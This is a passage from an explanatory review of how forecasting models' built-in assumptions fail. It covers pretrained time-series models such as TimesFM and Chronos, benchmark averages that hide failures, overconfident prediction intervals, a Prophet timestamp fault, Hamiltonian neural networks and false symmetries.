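Another difficulty is that real test series may already be in a pretrained model's training data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count that found only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were in none of the 22 models' training data. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes, with histories of 24 to 200 values, and used each method to forecast the next 12 values.

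This gave 36 combinations of process and length. In each one, a method's ratio is its average MASE divided by that of the most accurate method. TimesFM-3's ratio never exceeded 1.31, and in the typical combination it was within 1% of the best method. Automatic ARIMA, which chooses among autoregressive models and differences the data when tests indicate that it is needed, reached 2.22. The highest ratios for the other classical methods ranged from 3.00 to 5.65.

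The other pretrained models were less robust. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for a smaller model called TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Ebrahim and colleagues ran TimesFM-2.5 with two configurations and got similar results, so the settings do not explain the gap between the two TimesFM versions.

The comparison with classical methods depends partly on seasonal series with only two cycles of history. On these series, automatic ARIMA left out the seasonal pattern, while the seasonal naive forecast, which was given the correct period, did well enough to be a demanding benchmark. Without these cases, ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. In a further test with varied parameters, where the classical methods had to detect the season themselves, the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA.

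TimesFM-3's worst case was on series with a true cycle whose seasonal pattern changed gradually. ARIMA's error on these series was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's once it had at least four cycles to learn from, and the seasonal naive forecast was more accurate than TimesFM-3 at every length. A model's ability to continue a perfect sine wave is therefore weak evidence that it handles seasonality in real data well.

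Pretrained models failed in a different way over a longer horizon. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series that rise along an S-shaped curve and level off near 200, then had the models forecast the next 48 steps from a point on the plateau. All three pretrained models tested forecast a decline. By the last step, the average forecast had fallen to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. Their MASE was between 5.3 and 12.2, compared with 1.1 for the last-value forecast.

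Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause. The models may have been returning towards the mean, since the input window averages about 66 and all three forecasts ended between that average and the latest value. The models may also have learned to expect cycles, since a rise followed by a plateau resembles the first half of a wave, and a fall would come next. In either case, the forecast has the same form as the false recoveries described earlier, except that the level comes from the series' own history instead of a fixed parameter.

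TimesFM-3 also had problems at long horizons on the other eight processes. Its worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for ARIMA, although it typically remained slightly closer than ARIMA to the best method.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different models over different horizons, which explains part of their disagreement.

| Study | Pretrained models | Longest horizon on artificial data | Result on trends |
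|---|---|---|---|
| Cherif | Chronos-Bolt-small, Chronos-T5-small | 24 steps | Chronos-Bolt too flat, especially on exponential growth |
| Jander and colleagues | Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 | 200 steps | Chronos-2 continued the drift, TimesFM-2.5 reduced it |
| Ebrahim and colleagues | TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt-base, TiRex | 48 steps for the first three, 12 for the others | False declines after growth had ended |

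Cherif expects the flattening to appear in larger models too, but tested only small versions of Chronos. The result for Chronos-2 suggests that the flattening may not occur in every model even within the Chronos family.

TimesFM-3 can also err in the opposite direction, by extending a recent movement much too far. Ebrahim and colleagues tested it on 101 US economic series for January 2025 to June 2026, a period after its documented training data ended. Its average MASE was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for ARIMA, though the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised its average because it made this error on them, for example by extending the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates. A user therefore cannot correct these models by making every trend steeper.

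### Design choices that create a leaning

Yu and colleagues traced several biases to three design choices: patch size, how the model represents numbers internally, and the training loss. They mainly compared Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, which have the same type of network, similar sizes and similar training data.

Patch size acts as an assumption about whether rapid changes are meaningful, because large patches favour slow movements. Yu and colleagues gave two versions of Chronos-Bolt a signal made of one slow wave and one fast wave. The version that read patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while the version that read single values captured it better. When the fast movement was only noise, the larger patches helped because the model ignored it.

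Patches can also obscure a cycle. If hourly data has a daily cycle and each patch holds 16 values, successive patches start at different times of day, and the sequence of patches repeats only every 48 hours. The network then has to recover a 24-hour pattern from patches that do not line up with it.

The second choice concerns how numbers enter the network. Chronos gives each token its own list of internal numbers, initially random, so the network must learn that 0.96 and 0.97 are close. Chronos-Bolt computes these lists with a continuous function, so close values have similar lists from the start. Yu and colleagues found that this difference makes Chronos concentrate on the stretch of history that best matches the present and copy what followed. Copying works perfectly on a regular sine wave. On a wave that grew and then faded, Chronos copied the growing part and forecast larger swings, although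 the true swings were shrinking. Chronos-Bolt forecast this series better.

Two constructed signals show how a preference for repetition can help or hurt:

- In the first, an irregular stretch of data from a chaotic system appears at the beginning of the history and again at the end. A model can forecast it by matching the two copies. Chronos-Bolt, which preserves repetition better, did better than TimesFM.
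- In the second, two kinds of wave take turns. One has a constant height of 1, and the other has a height equal to the time elapsed, so after 50 time units it swings between about −50 and 50. Chronos-Bolt concentrated on the constant wave and forecast badly. TimesFM separated the two kinds of interval more accurately.

Each signal is a single example, and Yu and colleagues describe such examples as highly dependent on context. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM also differ in both architecture and training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

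The third choice is the training loss. TimesFM trains on squared error, which pulls its forecasts towards the average outcome, as the first section described. Chronos-Bolt instead trains on a loss for which the best single forecast is the median. If many rising series in the training data soon levelled off, the median continuation of a rise would be flatter than the rise itself. This could explain Cherif's result, but nobody has tested it directly.

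Using the median as the point forecast can understate demand for products that sell only occasionally. In one of the processes in Ebrahim and colleagues' study, about 70% of the values were zero, so the median was zero or close to it. TimesFM-3's point forecast was also close to zero, and a shop that ordered accordingly would keep running out of stock. The model's nine quantiles contained the missing information about demand, and averaging them removed almost all of this bias without retraining.

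### What further training repaired

Benchmark averages over thousands of series can hide failures on very simple ones. To expose such failures, *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench, which tests models on series generated by 28 artificial processes. Some have an obvious continuation, such as a straight line, an exponential curve or a sine wave. Others, such as a random walk, have a known best forecast even though the outcome is unpredictable. Chronos-2 and two other pretrained models, Moirai and Toto, forecast 48 values of each series from the preceding 208.

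One measure is how often a forecast errs towards the historical average, where 0.5 is balanced. Across trends and cycles, Chronos-2 scored 0.69, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80, which suggests a pull towards that average. However, the measure covers only the direction of errors, not their size. On straight lines, for example, Chronos-2 scored 0.98, but its error was only 1% of the error from forecasting the historical average.

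The weakness on exponential growth was larger. The true series moved 1.9 times as far at each step as Chronos-2 predicted. The model's error was still only 37% of the last-value forecast's error, so it captured a large part of the growth.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also found that the models rely heavily on a series' own past. In one test, they gave the models a second series that was a copy of the target shifted 48 steps ahead, so it contained every value they had to forecast. On random walks, Chronos-2's error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the last-value forecast's error. When the second series was unrelated to the target, Chronos-2's error did not change, but Moirai's and Toto's rose to more than 4.6 times the last-value forecast's error.

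Chronos-2 also made little use of upstream readings when forecasting river flow. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between two measuring stations on the Delaware River, so the upstream flow predicts the downstream flow. Adding the upstream readings reduced Chronos-2's error by 6%, but it reduced the error of a simple linear model with 840 parameters by 24%, which made the two models almost equally accurate.

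Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on selected tests to find out whether such weaknesses were permanent. Training on exponential series alone improved three measures of its exponential forecasts, including the average percentage error, by more than half. Rescaling had therefore not removed the information Chronos-2 needed to continue the growth, and the weakness more likely came from a lack of suitable training. This finding does not extend to the original Chronos, whose fixed range of tokens caps its forecasts regardless of training.

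Training on series with a perfect leading indicator also helped, but less. On pure noise from a normal distribution, the error fell from 1.00 to 0.72 times that of forecasting the average, although a model that used the indicator fully would have had no error. The average percentage error on the same series rose more than fourfold, but this measure is less trustworthy here because percentage errors become enormous when outcomes are close to zero. On one type of noise with extreme outliers, both measures became worse.

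Further training on all 28 processes at once was the least successful attempt at repair. The median improvement was 4.6% in percentage error and 1.4% in error relative to simple baselines. Gains on some patterns came at the expense of others, and the model still made little use of leading indicators. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot support all these skills at once, but concede that longer training or a different optimisation method might help. They report only one learning rate and batch size for all their experiments, so the training procedure remains a possible cause.

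## Why do accuracy scores and prediction intervals give no warning?

Accuracy scores can miss a false assumption when it happens to hold in the test data, which may contain the same cycles as the training data. They can also miss it because a few very bad forecasts among thousands barely change an overall score. Prediction intervals usually do not reveal the problem either, because most methods compute them as if the model were correct.

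### A good average with bad forecasts inside it

Suppose a retailer compares two models on 10,000 products. Each product's score is the model's error divided by the error of the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better and 1 means the model ties with the naive forecast.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary products | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 100 fast-growing products | 5.00 | 0.85 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.842 | 0.850 |
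| Geometric mean | 0.815 | 0.850 |

Model A scores better on both averages, although its errors on the growing products are five times those of a naive forecast. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) hides more of this failure because large values raise it less than they raise the arithmetic mean. If model A's errors on those 100 products were 50 times the naive ones, the arithmetic mean would rise to 1.29 and reveal the problem, but the geometric mean would be 0.834, still better than model B's.

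*Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) describes how GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, computes its scores. Evaluators divide each error by the seasonal naive forecast's error, then take the geometric mean over all tasks. The geometric mean has the advantage that the ranking of the models doesn't depend on which baseline supplies the denominators, but it also gives little weight to rare, severe failures.

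A model's overall ranking doesn't show how much its rank varies between tasks. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares 14 models on GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks. Chronos-2 had a median rank of 3 for point forecasts but came last on at least one task, and every model came first on some tasks and near the bottom on others.

*IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in industrial data from nine sources. One of its scores, the CRPS, compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. Overall, Chronos-2 scored 0.539 and TiRex-2 scored 0.537. But on readings from one small power grid, Chronos-2 scored 0.948, barely better than the seasonal naive forecast, while TiRex-2 scored 0.542. Scores typically differed by 0.19 between sources but by only 0.08 between models on the same source.

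An average can also hide large errors at important moments within a single series. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained models on road speeds, which switch abruptly between free flow and congestion. The average error was about 3 mph overall but reached 11 mph during the transitions, when the models' 90% intervals covered as few as 55% of outcomes. Most readings come from free-flowing traffic, so they dominate the average. If transitions made up 5% of readings, for example, halving the error during transitions would lower the overall error only from 3 mph to about 2.7 mph.

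Wang and colleagues also tried a simple baseline that samples from each sensor's past speeds. It had better coverage during transitions than any of the pretrained models, but its overall accuracy was far worse. Anyone choosing by average error would reject it, even if they mainly wanted the forecasts to warn of congestion.

### Test data that share the assumption

A test can expose a false assumption only if the test data violate it. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that the nine standard datasets for long-range forecasting rarely do. Most of them record electricity use, transformer readings, road traffic or weather, and their daily, weekly or yearly cycles continue from the training period into the test period. A model that assumes a cycle will therefore pass most of these tests, even if it would forecast a series without one badly. The exchange-rate dataset is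 the one clear exception.

Saqur and colleagues showed how easy the cyclical data are to forecast by fitting autoregressions, which predict a series as a weighted sum of its past values. On the hourly transformer readings in ETTh1, an autoregression had an error of 0.422 when forecasting 720 steps ahead, compared with 0.467 for TimeMixer++, a neural network from 2025. Some neural networks were more accurate than the autoregressions on the 15-minute transformer readings. Saqur and colleagues also took most of the neural results from other papers, so small differences mean little. But it is hard to argue that a benchmark measures progress on difficult forecasting problems when such an old method nearly matches the best results.

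The choice of test period can cause the same problem. Many studies test forecasts on a single stretch at the end of each series, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the errors may then reflect patterns peculiar to that stretch, such as a holiday season. They recommend moving the forecast date forward repeatedly and testing at each date.

This gives a fairer picture of ordinary conditions, but all the dates may still fall before the first break. If a series has a 5% chance of a location shift each year, a four-year test has an 81% chance of containing none. Testing on thousands of series from the same four years helps less than it seems to, because a pandemic or a financial crisis changes many of them at once. Google's flu model passed its test because the season left out of the fitting was another ordinary winter.

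### Missing and mismatched baselines

A comparison with the right naive forecast exposes many of these failures, but researchers often leave it out. The paper that introduced Autoformer did not compare it with the last-value forecast on exchange rates, so Hewamalage and colleagues made the comparison. The last-value forecast had a lower mean squared error at all four horizons, with 0.078 against Autoformer's published 0.197 at 96 days and 0.817 against 1.447 at 720 days. When they reran Autoformer, its error was again higher than the last-value forecast's at every horizon.

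Hewamalage and colleagues criticise several later papers for claiming superior results on the same exchange-rate data without making this comparison. Those papers followed an established test set-up, so they repeated its flaw.

A published result that beats the naive forecast may not be reproducible. The paper on a network called FiLM reported an error of 0.727 when forecasting 720 days ahead, compared with 0.817 for the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code five times and got errors between 1.100 and 1.491, all worse than the naive forecast.

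A baseline with the wrong assumption is hardly better than no baseline. Informer, a network whose paper won an award at a leading AI conference in 2021, was compared with an ARIMA model that had no seasonal part, even though the data had strong daily cycles. On the ETTh1 dataset, forecasting 720 steps ahead, the ARIMA model's error was 0.659 and Informer's was 0.269. When Hewamalage and colleagues added Fourier terms for the daily and yearly cycles to ARIMA, its error fell to 0.140.

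Current benchmarks have partly solved this problem. GIFT-Eval and IND-Eval both divide by the seasonal naive forecast's error, so nobody can leave that comparison out. But the seasonal naive forecast assumes a cycle, which makes it easy to beat on series that have none. On the rising line in the section on cycles, the seasonal naive forecast's first-year error was 12 times the monthly rise, and the last-value forecast's averaged 6.5 times. A forecast with an average error of 9 times the rise would score 9 / 12 = 0.75, which looks like a 25% improvement, but the last-value forecast would score a better 6.5 / 12 = 0.54. Ebrahim and colleagues note that GIFT-Eval also includes automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing among its baselines, so a reader who looks beyond the main score can find better comparisons.

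### Flat forecasts that win or look robust

A forecast that is useless for the decision at hand can still get the best result on some accuracy scores. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation of a product that sells only occasionally, a forecast of zero for every period had the lowest MASE at every history length, ahead of all five pretrained models, but a shop that followed it would never order anything. The problem is visible with squared error, where the average of past sales clearly beats the zero forecast.

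*TimeSynth* (Haque, Goudar and colleagues, 2026) describes a flat or oversimplified forecast that appears robust. The researchers tested twelve models, three of them linear, on artificial waves modelled on pulse and heart recordings. Each model received 50 readings and forecast the next 100. In one family of signals, the training waves had frequencies between 0.85 and 1.10 cycles per second, and the test waves were progressively slower or faster.

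The linear models failed to represent the waves' timing even within the training range. Their forecasts there collapsed to a simple oscillation or to the average, and their mean phase error was between 54 and 63, compared with about 7 for the best nonlinear models. As the frequencies moved away from the training range, the linear models' timing errors hardly changed, which could be mistaken for robustness, while the nonlinear models sometimes followed the new timing and sometimes missed it badly.

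The range of frequencies probably explains the collapse. Over the 100 forecast steps, which last ten seconds, the slowest training wave completes 8.5 cycles and the fastest 11, so the waves drift out of step. A linear model applies the same weights to every wave, and late in the forecast its best compromise is a weak wave or a nearly flat line.

A constant forecast can seem stable because its error stays the same when the wave's frequency changes. For a wave that swings between −1 and 1, a constant forecast of 0 has a mean squared error of 0.5 at any frequency. A model that continues the training frequency perfectly has an error of 0 before the frequency shifts and about 1 afterwards, once its forecast is out of step with the actual wave. The constant forecast is therefore more robust if judged by the change in error. It is also more accurate after the shift, so it can be the safer choice,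 but its stability is not evidence that it has captured the pattern.

The linear models in *TimeSynth* had average absolute errors between 0.079 and 0.089 on unshifted waves, while most nonlinear models had errors below 0.06. In the family with drifting waves, the linear models' absolute errors rose sharply after a frequency shift. They looked robust only in their timing and frequency errors, and only to someone who ignored how large those errors were before the shift. Autoformer, a nonlinear model, had errors about as large as the linear models' errors.

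Looking at a chart does not reliably expose the problem. When a last-value forecast is updated with each new observation, its line follows the real series one step behind, which looks very convincing, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. Viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the error is the vertical gap. If sales jump by 10 in a day, the forecast line makes the same jump a day later and seems to track sales well, but it was wrong by 10 on the day of the jump.

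### A timestamp fault in Prophet

Software can also contain assumptions about how data are stored. Ericsson Cognitive Labs' *Prophet*, a blog post from March 2026, describes a fault caused by such an assumption in Prophet, a popular forecasting library that adds seasonal waves to a trend. Some of the team's models gave sensible forecasts, while others fitted to similar data failed badly.

The team reproduced the fault with daily views of the American football player Peyton Manning's Wikipedia page, keeping the last 300 days for testing. They loaded the same file with two data tools. The forecast was accurate with pandas but far off with Polars, even over the period used to fit the model.

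Prophet calculates its Fourier terms from the number of days since the start of 1970. The computer stores each date as a whole number, and Prophet read this number as nanoseconds, which was correct in the pandas version. Polars stored microseconds, so its numbers were a thousand times smaller. Prophet still divided by a billion to get seconds, which made each day count as a thousandth of a day. A weekly wave then took 7,000 days, or about 19 years, to complete, and a yearly wave took a thousand years. The seasonal terms could no longer fit the weekly and yearly patterns in the data.

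Prophet raised no error or warning because the arithmetic was valid. The trend and intervals looked reasonable. The team also checked that the two tables were equal, and the check passed because it compared the dates but not the units in which they were stored. A stricter comparison that included data types found the difference. After a new version of pandas stopped using nanoseconds by default, Prophet 1.3.0 fixed the fault by calculating elapsed time in a way that works for any unit.

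The violated assumption was about the format of the data. Prophet suited the series themselves, since page views do have weekly and yearly patterns. A single chart was enough to show that something was wrong, but a team with thousands of series looks at very few charts. The post describes how someone could see a bad forecast, evaluate the whole collection, and find that the metrics looked good.

### Intervals that assume the model is true

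Most methods calculate a prediction interval by using the fitted model to estimate how far noise could push the series from the forecast. Some also allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. Neither calculation includes the possibility that the model has the wrong form or that its mean is out of date.

The AR(1) example from the section on stability shows the effect. The model assumes a mean of 100 and φ = 0.8, but the true mean has risen to 110. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Over five steps, the noise accumulates to a variance of

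1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁶ + 0.8⁸ = 2.48

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, 1.57, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 1.57 = 3.1 on either side of the forecast. The average error is 6.7.

| Steps ahead | Reach of 95% interval | Average error | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.0 | 2.0 | 48% |
| 5 | ±3.1 | 6.7 | 1% |
| 10 | ±3.2 | 8.9 | Less than 0.1% |

The assumption that biases the forecast also narrows the prediction interval. If the series always returns to 100, it cannot stray far for long, so the model's interval stops widening at about ±3.3. With the same noise, a random-walk model's interval would keep widening, reaching ±4.4 at five steps and ±6.2 at ten.

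Intervals can also become too wide once the fitting data include the break. Refitting the model to a long record split evenly by the shift, as in the section on stability, again gives a mean of 105, and with this smaller noise φ rises to 0.98. The five-step interval widens to ±4.4, and 98% of outcomes at the new level fall inside it. Ebrahim and colleagues found a larger effect in series with a sudden jump in their history. The classical methods' 80% intervals covered between 97% and almost 100% of outcomes, because the jump inflated their estimates of ordinary noise. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and covered 83% to 89%. Intervals that are too wide are safer than ones that are too narrow, but they lead a shop to hold too much stock and give it no warning that a break has occurred.

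### More data can make a wrong model more confident

Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible parameter value and update these probabilities as data arrive. If one of the values is correct, the updated probabilities, called the posterior, normally concentrate on it. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior generally concentrates even when every value is wrong. It settles on the value, or set of values, whose predictions are closest to the true process. Closest here means giving the data the highest average log probability.

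Suppose a model assumes a single fixed mean and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, but half of the observations fluctuate around 100 and half around 110. The posterior for the mean will be centered near 105, with a standard deviation of 1/√n after n observations. Its 95% range runs from about 104.8 to 105.2 after 100 observations and from 104.98 to 105.02 after 10,000. The range is now ten times narrower, yet the observations are almost never close to 105. If the model also estimates the standard deviation of the noise, it gets about 5.1, which makes its forecast intervals wide enough to cover most outcomes, but the posterior for the mean still narrows around 105 as observations accumulate.

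Comparing several models does not help if all of them are wrong. Suppose the true level is 100 and a forecaster considers only 101 and 101.1, with equal initial probabilities. After 100 observations with the same noise, the odds will typically be about 36,000 to 1 in favour of 101. These odds show that 101 is the better of the two, but they are easily misread as near-certainty that 101 is correct.

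In 1982, Halbert White published a corresponding result for maximum likelihood, the most common non-Bayesian way to fit a model. When the model's assumptions are wrong, the estimates converge to the values that bring the model closest to the truth, and the usual formulas for their standard errors are generally invalid. White derived standard errors that remain valid, but they measure only the uncertainty about those values, not how far the model remains from the truth.

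### Coverage that is right only on average

Like an average error, a single coverage figure for all forecasts can hide failures, because intervals that are too wide in some cases can offset intervals that are too narrow in others. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 80% to 83% of outcomes at each history length, averaged over the nine processes. But coverage for individual combinations of process and length ranged from 58% to 92%.

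*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures this cancellation for 14 pretrained models on 55 datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of outcomes that fall below given levels. Calculating it separately for each step ahead gave an error 40% higher on average than pooling all steps. Errors also cancelled between high and low forecasts. When a small version of the model Moirai predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below a level that 10% should fall below, but errors in the opposite direction at low predicted values offset this in the overall figure.

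Recalibration, a common repair, adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match its past coverage. On daily traffic data from Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across the benchmark, one such method reduced the pooled error by 37% but the step-by-step error by only 19%. A single correction moves the coverage at every horizon in the same direction. If 80% intervals cover 90% of outcomes at short range and 70% at long range, and both ranges contribute equally, pooled coverage is 80%, so recalibration changes neither.

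The standard scores for probabilistic forecasts don't measure coverage alone either, because they also improve with more accurate forecasts and narrower intervals. In Ebrahim and colleagues' test on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, TimesFM-3 had the best such score of six methods, but its 80% intervals covered only 76.5% of outcomes. The 80% intervals from a combination of classical methods covered 80.1%.

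*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration directly for five pretrained models on six datasets. The short-range results are fairly reassuring. Calibration error was near or below 5 percentage points on every dataset except patent counts, and the models were better calibrated than ARIMA and an older neural network. The error grew with the horizon, but on three datasets it was still around 5 points or less at 64 steps.

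Calibration was worse when a model had to build a long forecast from shorter blocks. In the simplest method, the model forecasts one block, then uses its median forecast as observed data to forecast the next. Each new block therefore ignores the uncertainty accumulated in earlier blocks. On a random walk with noise of standard deviation 1 and blocks of 16 steps, the true standard deviation at step 17 is √17 ≈ 4.1, but the restarted model uses 1. Its 95% interval at that step covers only about 37% of outcomes.

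More careful methods carry several possible futures from one block to the next. Adler and colleagues found that models using these methods were still consistently overconfident at long range. With one of the methods and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, coverage was often more than 15 percentage points below the stated level. Longer blocks reduced the overconfidence, and two models that forecast the whole horizon at once were not significantly over- or underconfident. *AdaPTS* (2025) also reports that predicted ranges for readings from electrical transformers became too narrow as the horizon grew.

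Adler and colleagues did not test how a shift in the data affects calibration, and they leave the question for future work. In the AR(1) example, the five-step intervals cover 95% of outcomes while the mean stays at 100, but coverage drops to 1% for forecasts made immediately after the mean shifts.

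## Do built-in physical laws and symmetries fail in the same way?

Built-in physical laws and symmetries fail in much the same way as built-in cycles and fixed levels. A model that conserves energy forecasts a pendulum that never slows down, and a model that ignores orientation confuses 6 with 9. However, these assumptions are often close enough to the truth to improve predictions. Researchers can also test a symmetry directly by transforming the data.

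### A network that cannot lose energy

A pendulum's state consists of its position q and its momentum p. An ordinary network for predicting motion takes q and p and outputs their rates of change. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, proposed a network that outputs a single number, H, which plays the role of energy. The rates of change then follow from the equations of Hamiltonian mechanics:

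rate of change of q = slope of H with respect to p
rate of change of p = −(slope of H with respect to q)

For a simple spring, H = q²/2 + p²/2, so q changes at the rate p and p at the rate −q. H then changes at the rate q × p + p × (−q) = 0. The same cancellation happens for any H the network learns, so the learned H stays constant throughout its forecasts.

On a simulated spring without friction, this network and an ordinary one predicted the immediate motion about equally well, but over a long forecast the ordinary network's energy error was about 450 times as large.

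Real pendulums lose energy to friction. Suppose one loses 5% of its amplitude on each swing, so after n swings it has 0.95ⁿ of its original amplitude.

| Swings | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True amplitude | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Energy-conserving model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The forecast looks like a normal pendulum, and short-range tests barely reveal the error because, with 50 readings per swing, the real pendulum's amplitude falls by only 0.1% from one reading to the next. More data would not help. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues point out in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) that Hamiltonian motion has no resting point that draws in all nearby states, so no choice of H can reproduce a pendulum coming to rest. The norm bound in the section on stability prevented lasting growth but allowed decay, while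 this constraint rules out both.

Greydanus and colleagues call friction a "fundamental limitation", yet their energy-conserving network seemed to do well on data from a real, slightly damped pendulum. Its error on the immediate motion was almost three times the ordinary network's, but its energy error over a longer forecast was only 0.014, against 0.39 for the ordinary network. Sosanya and Greydanus (2022), in *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, used data from the same pendulum and got the opposite ranking, with an energy error of 0.010 for the conserving network and 0.0012 for the ordinary one. The ranking reversed because the ordinary network's error fell, while the conserving network's hardly changed. The two studies used different training settings and divided the data differently. A model with a false law built in can therefore look good because it is compared with a weak model,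 just as some neural networks looked good until they were compared with the right naive forecast.

### Adding friction to the model

Sosanya and Greydanus added a second network for friction. It outputs another single number, D, and the model adds the slopes of D to the motion computed from H. Together, H and D can represent any smooth pattern of motion, including motion that loses energy, but the model no longer guarantees that energy stays constant when it should.

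The table shows mean squared errors in the predicted rates of change.

| Data | Ordinary network | Hamiltonian network | With friction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring with friction | 0.0001 | 0.63 | 0.00006 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.00095 |
| Ocean surface currents | 0.181 | 0.146 | 0.143 |

On the simulated spring, which has strong friction, the Hamiltonian network's failure was obvious. On the real pendulum, its error was only about a quarter higher than the ordinary network's, although its energy error over a longer forecast was eight times as high. The ocean currents mostly circulate, so the conservation assumption is nearly true for them, and the Hamiltonian network outperformed the ordinary one.

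A separate friction term also allows predictions for conditions outside the training data. Sosanya and Greydanus multiplied D by a constant and predicted the spring's motion under weaker and stronger friction quite accurately. However, data alone do not determine how to divide the motion between H and D. For example, H = q × p and D = (q² − p²)/2 produce the same motion, so a model could fit the data perfectly and still attribute the wrong part of the motion to friction.

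*Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) uses a port-Hamiltonian network, which learns terms for friction and outside forces.

### Which assumption produced the gains

Hamiltonian networks combine several assumptions, which Gruver and colleagues tested separately. They found that energy conservation did not explain the networks' success. At a given level of forecast error, Hamiltonian and ordinary networks violated the true conservation law about equally. A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy function, H, but training fits only the slopes of H, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in H. The constant 100% in the pendulum table therefore applies only to a network that has learned the true energy.

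They also trained ordinary networks with a penalty for departing from Hamiltonian form. The penalty helped very little, even when the networks followed that form closely.

Most of the gain came from a simpler assumption, called second-order structure. Velocity is the rate of change of position, so the network only has to learn acceleration. When Gruver and colleagues built this into an ordinary network, it performed almost as well as a Hamiltonian one on many systems. The Hamiltonian network still did better on chains of pendulums described by angles, where the formula for energy is simpler than the formulas for the accelerations.

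Second-order structure holds with or without friction, so Gruver and colleagues could keep it and drop energy conservation. On damped pendulums, the resulting model performed as well as a Hamiltonian network with added force terms while using a fraction of the parameters. They then tested the models on simulated robots, which gain energy from motors and lose it when they hit the ground. The Hamiltonian network did worse than an ordinary network on every robot, and the network with second-order structure did best.

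The failure on the robots was visible because the Hamiltonian network fit even its training data poorly. The slightly damped pendulum is the more dangerous case, since a small violation of energy conservation barely affects the fit, but the resulting error accumulates over a long forecast.

### The least error a false symmetry can cause

A symmetry is a transformation, such as a rotation, that leaves a relationship unchanged. A model f is equivariant if its output transforms in step with its input:

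f(gx) = g f(x)

Here x is the input and g is the transformation. If someone turns a map of today's wind by 90°, an equivariant model's forecast for tomorrow also turns by 90°. In the special case of invariance, the output doesn't change, so f(gx) = f(x). An invariant model that learns to recognise a cup in one orientation recognises it in all of them.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the minimum error that a false symmetry causes. For example, a rotation-invariant classifier must give the same label to every rotated version of an input. If the true labels of those versions differ, the classifier makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common one. Its minimum error rate is therefore the share of the data whose true label is not the most common among its rotated versions.

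A printed 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, a rotation-invariant classifier gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, so its overall error rate is at least 10%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared this limit with real networks.

| Accuracy on printed digits | All digits | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Invariant network | 92.5% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
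| Theoretical limit for invariance | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The invariant network slightly exceeded the limit, probably because an upside-down 9 differs from a 6 in some fonts. Its overall accuracy of 92.5% might well pass a routine check, although it misread more than a third of the 6s. On handwritten digits, where 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, it read 94% of the 6s correctly. But this network was also invariant to mirror images, and it did worse than the ordinary network on handwritten 2s and 5s, which look like mirror images of each other.

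An invariant model must give the same answer for all versions of an input. When the answer is a number, the best prediction is the average of the true answers, so the model's mean squared error is at least their variance. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2022) gives a similar bound for equivariant models. Suppose the correct forecast for a rotated wind map differs by 2 metres per second from the rotated version of the original map's correct forecast. An equivariant model's two forecasts must match after rotation, so at least one of them is wrong by 1 metre per second or more.

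### When an inexact symmetry still helps

These bounds apply only if both versions of an input occur in the data. If a camera views a table at an angle, rotating the picture produces an image that the camera could never take. The model must treat the two images alike, but no real example contradicts this requirement. Researchers call such a symmetry extrinsic rather than incorrect.

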